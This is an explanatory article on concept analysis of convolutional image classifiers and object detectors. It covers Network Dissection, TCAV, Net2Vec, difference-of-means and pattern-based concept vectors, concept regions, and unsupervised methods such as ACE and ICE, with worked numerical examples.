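# Concept analysis of convolutional neural networks and its adaptation to object detectors

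## Convolutional networks, object detectors and the question concept analysis asks

Concept analysis is a group of methods for studying what a trained image-recognition network has learned in terms of concepts. A concept here is anything a person can name and point to in an image, such as an object, a part of one, a material, a texture or a colour. The analyst leaves the network unchanged and searches the numbers it computes between image and answer for patterns that go with a concept such as "head", "leg" or "striped". This can work even if the network never received a label for the concept. For example, a pedestrian detector draws boxes around people and outputs nothing about their limbs, but an engineer who has to vouch for it may want to know whether anything inside it corresponds to a leg.

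Schwalbe (2022) reviewed more than thirty such methods in *Concept Embedding Analysis* while working at the car-parts maker Continental. Manual inspection of an algorithm is an important safety measure under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, but nobody can inspect millions of weights by eye. If parts of the computation correspond to words, an inspector can at least check the network against ordinary knowledge, for example that eyes usually belong to something that moves.

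### From image to activation maps

A colour image is an array of numbers whose dimensions are height, width and channels, with one channel each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes this array through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer turns the array it receives into a new one, which also has a height, a width and a number of channels. The new array a layer produces for one image is the layer's activation map.

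A convolutional layer computes its activation map with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three positions high and three wide, that extends through all the incoming channels. The layer places the filter over one position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and usually sets negative results to zero. It then moves to the next position and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Each filter produces one number per position, and these numbers form one channel of the activation map, so a layer with 512 filters produces 512 channels. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one part of an image also responds to that edge elsewhere in the image.

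Each number in the first layer depends on a patch of three by three image pixels. A second layer of the same kind combines three by three of those numbers, so its values depend on five by five pixels, and a third layer's on seven by seven. Most networks also shrink the height and width of the layer outputs, which makes the patch grow much faster. Deep in the network, one position can depend on a large part of the image, but it still corresponds to a place in the image, and concept analysis makes heavy use of this correspondence.

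VGG-16, an image classifier that many concept studies use, has 13 convolutional layers. The last one outputs 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. The 512 numbers at a single grid position are together called an activation pixel. At that layer, they represent one region of the image.

### From classifier to detector

A classifier reduces its last activation map to one score per class for the whole image. A detector also has to locate each object, however many the image contains. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) write a detector's output as a table with $N$ rows and $n_c + 4$ columns. Each row describes one box, with a score for each of the $n_c$ classes and four coordinates. With 80 classes, that is 84 numbers per box. Some detectors add an objectness score, which estimates how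 likely the box is to contain an object of any class.

A detector's backbone, usually a CNN much like a classifier's, computes image features, and its head turns them into boxes and scores. *YOLO Architecture Explained*, a guide from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, describes a "neck" between the backbone and the head that mixes features from several scales. In the standard design, the backbone supplies activation maps at three scales, with one position for every 8, 16 or 32 image pixels along each side. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, these maps are grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20, and the head makes predictions at all 8,400 positions.

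The result is many candidate boxes, or raw boxes. The standard version of the SSD detector produces 8,732 per image, whatever the image shows, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018). Most have low scores, and a threshold removes them. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so the detector needs a way to identify duplicates.

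The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, offset horizontally by 20 pixels, share 800 pixels and together cover 2,400. Their IoU is one third, even though half of each box lies inside the other.

Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicate boxes. *Efficient Single-Shot Multibox Detector for Construction Site Monitoring* (2018) describes the version used in SSD. For each class, the algorithm keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with that box exceeds 0.5, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. Suppose three "person" boxes have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The second has an IoU of 0.75 with the first and is deleted. The third surrounds a different person, has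 an IoU of only 0.1 with the first, and is kept. The "output" of a detector is therefore ambiguous, and an analyst has to specify a box, a class, and whether the box is taken before or after suppression.

Four detectors recur in the concept literature. Faster R-CNN works in two stages: a small network proposes regions likely to hold an object, then a second part classifies each region and adjusts its box (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025, *Explaining What Machines See*). Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN with a branch that outlines each object's shape (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017, *Mask R-CNN*). SSD skips the proposals and predicts boxes and classes in one pass, from activation maps of several sizes. YOLOv5 also works in one pass, with the backbone, neck and head described above. Ultralytics' YOLO series has since reached YOLO26, which keeps that layout and can run without non-maximum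 suppression.

### Concepts and heatmaps

Concept analysis tests whether a trained network holds information about a named concept, and identifies which layer and which channels or mixture of channels hold it. Schwalbe's definition of the field is roughly limited to whether, how well and in what form a layer represents the concept. Most people who want an explanation also want to know whether the output depends on that information, which is a separate question because later layers can ignore information that an earlier layer carries.

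The more familiar tool is the heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map. It colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a score, in simple versions by measuring how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat pictures whose heatmaps highlight the ears to different degrees. The heatmaps don't measure how important ears are to the class "cat", and a person would have to look through many pictures to form an impression. The user also cannot choose the concept. If a heatmap covers a zebra's flank, the reason may be the stripes, the outline of the body or the colour.

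A further problem with detectors, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, is that the heatmap for a detection typically resembles the predicted box, so it mostly repeats the detector's output. This is most true when the network uses nothing outside the object. In one of their examples, a network used a hurdle to mark out a horse. A heatmap can show that something beyond the horse mattered, but the viewer still has to guess what the network used from the hurdle. Their concept method isolated a feature for vertical bars.

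Concept-based methods differ first in when they introduce concepts. Post-hoc analysis starts from an existing network. Other methods design the network around concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, training ties each neuron of one layer to a labelled concept, and the final answer has to pass through that layer. This builds the explanation into the model but requires a new network, which Kim and colleagues note may take substantial resources for somebody who already has a good one. The design also doesn't guarantee that the neurons represent only their labelled concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes "concept leakage", in which the concept neurons jointly come to encode other information that raises accuracy.

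In supervised analysis, the analyst chooses the concepts and supplies labelled examples, so the analysis can only find those concepts. Unsupervised analysis looks for recurring patterns in the activations, which a person then names. It can find concepts that nobody thought to test, as well as patterns that have no good name.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation, such as a heatmap, covers one prediction, while a global one holds across a dataset. Kim and colleagues call a statement about all images of one class global, but *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls it semi-local and reserves "global" for the model's complete decision logic. Most concept analysis is post-hoc and global in the looser sense. There is less of it on detectors than on classifiers, and in 2025 Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad still described research on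 explaining detectors as relatively scarce.

### Network Dissection and the single channel

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single channel. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this systematically. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and treated every channel as if it were a tool for outlining each concept. For channel $k$ they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceed, across all images and positions. They enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the labelled image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. Then they compared that region with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$, summing over the images $x$:

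$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the result exceeded 0.04, and took the name of its best match.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share less than 8% of their area. Even the channels that Bau and colleagues chose to show on their project page, for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, score below 0.3. Scores are low partly because a region limited to 0.5% of all positions cannot fill a concept that takes up 5% of them, so its IoU cannot get much above 0.1. A channel with a low score can still be useful. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on a VGG-16 trained to recognise types of scene, reports a channel that matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. On a different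 set of photographs, that channel told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, although the network had never received a label for airplanes.

The 2017 study also found that colours and textures dominated the early layers, while objects and parts appeared mostly in the last. Among the channels that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic names did worse there partly because Broden had too few words for simple patterns.

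A channel can match a concept without affecting the network's output, so the 2020 study tested channels by switching them off, which means setting them to zero. VGG-16 distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Switching off four of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced this to 64.0%. Switching off the 20 most important channels reduced it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed. This is good evidence that the output depends on those channels, but weaker evidence that it depends on snow, because switching off a channel removes its response to everything, not only to the concept it was matched with.

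A channel can respond to more than the concept it is named after. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) show an AlexNet channel that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. They also argue that some concepts must be spread over several channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts needed to interpret a complicated scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. When they fitted a weighted combination of channels to outline each concept, the combination matched or beat the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in that layer and 91.6% in the first. The exceptions were mainly concepts with few training images or very small objects, which suggests poor fitting more than concepts encoded by a single channel. Outlining accuracy peaked with about 8 channels in the combination for parts and materials, and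 about 16 for objects.

One result from Network Dissection seems to conflict with Fong and Vedaldi's. When Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's 256 channels with random mixtures that lost no information, the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel dropped by 80%. But those mixtures were random, whereas Fong and Vedaldi fitted theirs to the concept. Both findings can hold, because a random direction in the space of activations usually matches concepts poorly, a single channel often matches one, and a fitted direction usually matches better still.

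Researchers call such a direction a concept vector, or concept activation vector. Net2Vec learns one weight per channel and applies the weights at each activation pixel, so it can mark where a concept appears. TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, learns a weight for every number in the layer's activation map and produces one result for the whole image. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

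## Fitting a concept vector from labelled examples

TCAV and Net2Vec obtain a concept vector in nearly the same way. The analyst collects examples with and without the concept, runs the images through the unchanged network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a simple classifier, called the concept model, to tell the two groups apart from these activations. If the classifier also succeeds on images not used for fitting, the analyst keeps the classifier's weights as the concept vector. The main difference is that an example is a whole image in TCAV but a single position within an image in Net2Vec.

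### From example images to a direction

In TCAV, a set of pictures defines the concept, such as photographs of striped things for "striped". The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and for one test Kim and colleagues took 30 per concept from an image search engine. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of images for three networks and recommend at least 60 per concept. But a typical concept in the Broden dataset has only about 50 labelled images (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*).

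The analyst also needs negatives, and the choice affects what the vector represents. The usual choice is a set of random photographs, which need no labelling. The alternative is to use examples of related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures as negatives for "striped". Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. It separates stripes from other textures, whereas a vector fitted against random photographs may partly separate close-ups of fabric from ordinary scenes. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses image segments instead of whole pictures, with segments of other concepts as the negatives.

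Next, the analyst runs every image through the network up to the chosen layer and writes the activation map out as one long list of numbers, $a(x)$. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, that list has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 entries. The concept model gives each entry a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = v \cdot a(x) + b$$

A positive score means "concept present". The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the activation space. The weight vector $v$ is normal (perpendicular) to this boundary and points to the side with the concept examples. Scaled to length 1, $v$ is the concept activation vector.

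Several standard classifiers can supply $v$ and $b$. The original TCAV code defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), according to Wenkmann and Garreau, and the official repository also offers logistic regression. An SVM places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and allows some errors if the groups overlap. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most likely.

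With 100,352 weights and perhaps 120 images, either classifier can nearly always separate the images it was fitted on, even with random labels. Kim and colleagues warn that a random set of images also produces a vector. The relevant accuracy is therefore that on held-out images, and they set aside a test set one third the size of the training set to measure it.

In their networks, held-out accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers. They treat these figures as lower bounds, since accuracy can also be low because there were too few examples or because the layer encodes the concept in a form that no linear model can detect. Accuracy can also depend heavily on the layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from scratch and fitted texture vectors at the end of each of its four blocks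 of layers after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They ranked the textures by how early in training and how well a linear model could recognise them. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top in every block. Someone who tested only the last block could easily have concluded that the network had learned little about waves.

The fitted vector can be compared with the activations of any new image. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. TCAV mainly uses the vector to compute a sensitivity score, which measures how a class score changes when the activations move slightly along $v$.

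### Why the concept model is linear

A more powerful classifier would often predict the concept more accurately, but its success would reveal less about the network. A deep classifier can learn to recognise stripes from raw pixels if it has enough examples. A layer's activations usually preserve much of the image, so such a classifier could also learn to recognise stripes from the activations, even if the network had done nothing to distinguish stripes.

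A linear model applied directly to pixels cannot reliably separate striped pictures from plain ones. A plain mid-grey picture is the pixel-by-pixel average of a picture of black and white stripes and the same picture with black and white swapped. Its score in a linear model is therefore the average of their scores, whatever the model's weights. If both striped pictures score above the threshold, the grey one does too.

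After one convolutional layer, a weighted sum can separate the striped pictures from the grey one. One filter responds to changes from dark to light and another to changes from light to dark, and the layer sets negative results to zero. Both striped pictures therefore produce large values, and the grey one produces none. If a linear model can detect a concept at some layer but not from the pixels, the layers up to that point must have made the concept linearly separable.

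This argument is weaker for concepts that are already simple in the pixels. A linear model can recognise a red surface from the red, green and blue values, so the high accuracy for colours throughout Kim and colleagues' networks does not show that the networks learned much about colour. Kim and colleagues instead defend linearity by citing earlier work in which linear combinations of channels carried meaningful information. Linearity also has a practical justification. The next layer begins by forming weighted sums too, so it can use whatever a linear model can read, although it may not.

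### Net2Vec: one decision per position

In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi fit the concept model to images in which annotators have marked the concept pixel by pixel. Each activation pixel is an example, positive if it lies inside the marked region and negative otherwise. Most negatives for "head" therefore come from the same photographs as the positives and show the rest of the animal or its surroundings. This makes it harder for the model to succeed by recognising the kind of photograph in which heads appear.

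The method keeps Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold for every channel $k$, written $T_k$. At each position $p$, the model adds up the weights of the channels that are above their thresholds and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

$$M_p(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_{k,p}(x) > T_k]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $A_{k,p}(x)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a 1×1 convolution, a filter that covers one position and all channels. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it has 512 weights, compared with 100,352 for TCAV.

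Net2Vec then enlarges the grid by interpolation to produce a mask of the concept's predicted location in the image. Fong and Vedaldi score the mask with the same dataset-wide IoU as Network Dissection, so images with large marked regions count for more than images with small ones. The mask cannot capture fine detail, because each position on a 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and an animal's ear may be smaller than that.

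Small concepts cause trouble during fitting too. If heads cover 5% of the image area on average, a model that answers "no head" everywhere is right at 95% of the pixels and has an IoU of zero. Fong and Vedaldi counter this with a weighted loss, the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_p \Big[\alpha\, M_p(x;w)\, L_p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1-M_p(x;w)\big)\big(1-L_p(x)\big)\Big]$$

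$N$ is the number of images, and $L_p(x)$ is 1 if the annotators marked pixel $p$ and 0 if they did not. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 minus the concept's average share of the image area. If heads cover 5% of the area on average, each head pixel has a weight of 0.95 and each other pixel a weight of 0.05. Since there are 19 times as many other pixels, the two groups have equal total weight. Fong and Vedaldi call this a binary cross-entropy, although the formula as printed lacks the usual logarithms. With logarithms, the loss is far larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

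The choice of method depends largely on the labels. TCAV needs only a folder of example images, and it can handle a concept with no particular location, such as the overall brightness of an X-ray. But its weights are tied to fixed positions, so if the example images always show the object in the centre, the vector may depend on that. Net2Vec needs pixel masks, which are laborious to produce, but each image then supplies many examples and the vector applies anywhere in the image. Because detectors have to locate objects, Net2Vec is the more natural starting point for them, though it needs some changes.

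Elisha and colleagues build a concept vector for the whole layer, then average it over all positions to get one weight per channel. They multiply each channel by its weight, add up the results and set negative sums to zero. This produces a map of the concept without requiring a separate segmentation model for each concept.

### Two channels, two directions

TCAV uses the normal to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector. A simpler candidate is the difference of means, which is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the other examples. The two vectors can point in clearly different directions, as an example with a two-channel layer shows.

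Suppose the concept is absent ($c = 0$) or present ($c = 1$). An unrelated factor $d$, perhaps the brightness of the background, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The first channel responds to both, with $a_1 = 2c + d$, and the second only to the background, with $a_2 = d$. With one image for each combination, the activations are:

| Concept $c$ | Background $d$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_1 - a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
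| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The classifier with the widest margin has the direction $(1, -1)$. It subtracts the second channel from the first, which cancels the background and leaves $2c$. Every image scores 2 if it contains the concept and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 1 separates the two groups.

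The average activation is $(3, 1)$ for images with the concept and $(1, 1)$ for images without it, so the difference of means is $(2, 0)$. Projecting onto this direction ranks the images by $a_1$ alone. A bright-background image without the concept then ties with a dark-background image that has it, since both have $a_1 = 2$. No threshold on $a_1$ classifies more than five of the six images correctly.

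Yet when the concept appears and the background stays the same, the activations $(a_1, a_2)$ change by exactly $(2, 0)$. A step of $(1, -1)$ adds the concept but also darkens the background by one unit, which lowers $a_2$.

The two directions are 45 degrees apart, which matters when someone uses the vector for more than recognising the concept. For example, an output equal to $a_2$ depends only on the background. It doesn't change along $(2, 0)$ but falls along the classifier normal, $(1, -1)$, so an analyst using the normal would wrongly conclude that the concept lowers the output. The second channel has a weight of $-1$ because it helps remove the background signal from the first, but someone reading the weights as a description of the concept could easily think that the concept suppresses the second channel.

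### The difference of means in real networks

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, computes the difference of means in a slightly different form. It subtracts the average over all images, $\mu_{\text{all}}$, from the average over the concept images, $\mu_c$. With $n_c$ concept images, $n_r$ random images and $\mu_r$ as the average of the random ones,

$$\mu_c - \mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,(\mu_c - \mu_r)$$

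The fraction changes only the length, so after scaling to length 1 the vector is the same. FastCAV's classification boundary passes through $\mu_{\text{all}}$.

Schmalwasser and colleagues relate the difference of means to an SVM through Fisher's linear discriminant, whose direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_r)$. Here $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group. If they vary independently and equally in all directions, $\Sigma^{-1}$ changes only the length, and Fisher's direction is the difference of means. An SVM gives the same direction as Fisher's method applied only to the support vectors, the examples that fix the boundary. In high-dimensional layers, most examples are support vectors. At the end of ResNet50, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones were support vectors.

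These assumptions are strong, and the one about variation does not hold for the two-channel layer, because both channels rise and fall together with the background within each group. Fisher's correction for this shared variation would turn $(2, 0)$ towards $(1, -1)$.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with an SVM on texture concepts, using 60 concept images and 60 random photographs at a time. The SVM finished within four days for seven networks. FastCAV's held-out accuracy was one or two percentage points higher in six of them and three points lower in the seventh. At the end of ResNet50, FastCAV took 0.3 seconds to compute one vector, while the SVM took 13.8. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe this as high, and it is for a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions,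 where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but it still corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees.

Some large failures also don't show up in the averages. At one layer of a vision transformer (a non-convolutional image network), an SVM recognised a concept with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with 55%, barely better than guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the averages of the two sets of examples are close together compared with the spread of the examples. The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 points for 2.8% of all vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

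No method was best in every test. In a smaller comparison on ResNet50, two other linear classifiers, ridge and logistic regression, scored 93% and 92%, ahead of FastCAV at 89% and the SVM at 87%. On Inception-v3, another image classifier, FastCAV led with 95% and both regressions scored 89%. The full Fisher method scored only 72% and 76% on the two networks, probably because 120 images are far too few to estimate how hundreds of thousands of activations vary together. Correcting for this shared variation should help in theory, but it can make the results worse when the variation is badly estimated.

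### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive the same direction differently. They start from the distinction between signal and distractors used in brain imaging, where researchers also fit linear classifiers to many measurements at once. The signal is the part of the activations that changes with the concept. Distractors are everything else, including random noise and unrelated properties of the image, such as the background in the two-channel layer. Fitting a classifier sets its weights to cancel distractors, so the weights depend on the distractors as well as the signal.

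Pahde and colleagues therefore reverse the regression. An ordinary concept model predicts the label $t$ from the activations. Theirs predicts each activation from the label, and the slopes form the pattern-based vector:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

For yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, a pattern-based vector equals the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It therefore has the same direction as the FastCAV vector, although the pattern-based method aims to capture the signal accurately and FastCAV aims for speed. The regression form of the pattern-based method also works for graded labels, such as how much of the image the concept fills, and an analyst can add a constraint that keeps most of the vector's entries at zero.

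Reversing the regression also removes a problem with scale. Suppose the first of the two channels produced values 1,000 times larger. The concept would then move the activations by $(2000, 0)$, and the difference of means would change to match. But the classifier's weight on that channel would be tiny, giving it the direction $(0.001, -1)$, almost perpendicular to the concept's effect. Pahde and colleagues prove that the weights also scale inversely with the channels in logistic regression without a penalty on the weights. Rescaling the channels beforehand reduces the problem, but they note that analysts commonly skip this step.

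Testing the directions on real networks requires knowing how a concept changes the activations. The test used three datasets in which each image could be produced with and without the concept: photographs of skin lesions with pasted-in timestamps, X-rays of children's hands with increased brightness, and computer-generated birds with exchangeable parts. The difference between the two versions' activation maps served as the true direction. As in the two-channel layer, the pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction, while the SVM better separated images with the concept from those without. This held at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets.

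The test somewhat favours the difference of means, which estimates the average of those true directions if the concept appears independently of everything else in the image. In photographs from a search engine, it does not. In the two-channel layer, suppose the collection with the concept contains the brightest background twice, and the one without it contains the darkest background twice. The difference of means becomes $(2.5, 0.5)$ and picks up some of the background, while the widest-margin classifier stays at $(1, -1)$ because its boundary depends on which combinations occur, not on how often. A difference of means therefore describes everything that distinguishes the two collections on average, so the analyst has to ensure that they differ mainly in the concept.

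This objection applies less to an experiment on correcting networks. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that learned to use the timestamps as a shortcut for melanoma, then trained them further with a penalty on any change in the output along the timestamp vector. In VGG-16, the timestamp's share of the heatmap fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based vector, but only to 55% with the SVM's. In the other two networks, the results for the two vectors differed by at most three percentage points. In ResNet18, the pattern-based vector raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73%, while the SVM's raised it only to 59%. However, the pattern-based vector also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

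Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier normals for deciding whether an image contains the concept. To test whether a layer distinguishes "leg" from "no leg", an analyst can use the classifier and its held-out accuracy. The difference of means is usually better for changing the activations or measuring how an output responds to the concept, provided the examples are balanced.

### Concepts that no single direction separates

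All of these methods assume that one direction can describe the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example where this assumption fails. A network classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras, and its last layer before the output has to arrange them so that linear boundaries separate the classes. Training does not require a linear boundary between striped and unstriped animals. Suppose two activations place tigers at $(1, 1)$, zebras at $(-1, -1)$, lions at $(1, -1)$ and cows at $(-1, 1)$. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped classes from the unstriped ones. Both groups have their average at $(0, 0)$, so the difference between the averages is zero and gives no direction.

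The layer clearly treats striped and unstriped animals differently, only not in a linear way. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region of the activation space, which may consist of several separate clusters. They use a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that is larger the closer two points are, and compare how densely the two kinds of examples surround a point $h$:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h, h_i^{-})$$

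The points $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations of $N$ examples with the concept and $N$ without it. Concept examples dominate where $\rho$ is positive. Evaluating this sum takes longer with more examples, so in practice an SVM with the same kernel replaces it, since the SVM needs only some of the examples. The concept region is the part of the space where the SVM predicts that the concept is present. In the example, the region would contain one area around the tigers and another around the zebras.

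A region does not provide a concept vector, because its boundary can curve and there may be no single direction along which the concept increases everywhere. TCAV's sensitivity score therefore no longer applies. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace it with the proportion of a class's images that fall inside the region. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs do, the score is 0.9. This score measures how closely the class and the concept are associated at this layer. The calculation does not involve the later layers, so the score would be the same if those layers made no use of stripes.

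A region is also easier to overfit than a linear model. With a kernel that responds only to very close neighbours, the classifier can enclose each training example in its own small area and fit any set of labels. Testing on held-out images can detect this kind of memorising, but it can't show whether the layer had already separated the concept or the kernel classifier contributed to the separation. The more flexible the kernel, the harder this is to tell.

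## Finding concepts without labels

An analyst who has no labelled examples, or doesn't want to choose the concepts in advance, can use unsupervised analysis, also called concept mining. Schwalbe sorts the methods into those that cluster activations and those that factorise a matrix of activations.

### Clustering image segments

The best-known clustering method is ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations). Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues tested it on the classifier Inception-v3 in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE takes about 50 images of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each image into segments of similar colour and texture. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, which range from bits of texture to whole objects. It stretches each segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with a fixed value and records the activations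 at one layer. The k-means algorithm, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages, then groups segments with similar activations. ACE discards segments far from the centre of their group. Each remaining group is a concept, and its segments serve as the example images for TCAV.

The most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they tried, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. A random guess among its 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

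In a test of coherence, 30 people had to find the one image out of six that did not belong. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones. They agreed less on names. When participants were asked to describe a concept in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". An engineer checking a pedestrian detector would need to know which of these the concept represented.

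ACE did worse in a later study. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts from the same class. With ACE's concepts, they were right 43% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Telling five concepts of one class apart is probably harder than spotting an intruder, which may explain much of the difference between the studies. Grobrügge and colleagues also object to ACE's method because stretching a segment changes its proportions and the colour around it is rarely neutral to the network, so the activations partly reflect the editing.

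### Factorising the activations

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, avoid cutting up images altogether. Their method, ICE, runs whole images through the network and treats each activation pixel as an example. It stacks these in a matrix $A$ and approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices:

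$$A \approx UV, \qquad A \ge 0,\; U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0$$

$A$ has a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. For 100 images at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, that makes 100 × 14 × 14 = 19,600 rows and 512 columns. The analyst chooses the number of concepts, say 10. $V$ then has 10 rows, each a concept vector of 512 numbers. $U$ has 19,600 rows and 10 columns, and its entries give the amount of each concept at each position.

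This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The algorithm searches for the $U$ and $V$ that minimise the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $UV$. It usually alternates between improving $U$ with $V$ fixed and improving $V$ with $U$ fixed, until the error stops falling. The non-negativity constraint suits most CNNs because their layers set negative results to zero, so $A$ contains no negative numbers. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because concepts can only add to an activation pixel and cannot cancel each other.

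A small case can be solved by hand. Take one image, a grid of two by two positions and a layer with three channels. The rows of $A$ are the top-left, top-right, bottom-left and bottom-right positions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

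The top-left row is twice $(1, 2, 0)$ and the bottom-right row is three times $(0, 1, 1)$. The bottom-left row, $(1, 3, 1)$, is the sum of the two vectors, so that position contains one unit of each concept. The top-right position contains neither.

To get a heatmap for the first concept, the analyst puts the first column of $U$, $(2, 0, 1, 0)$, back on the grid, with 2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. ICE scales the map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and highlights the region above 0.5. In the example, the scaled values before enlargement are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, so only the top-left position is above the threshold. For the second concept, only the bottom-right position is. The bottom-left position contains both concepts but is in neither highlighted region, because the threshold is relative to each concept's strongest response.

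For a new image, the analyst keeps $V$ fixed and solves only for the new rows of $U$, so the same vectors can be used for images that were not in the original factorisation.

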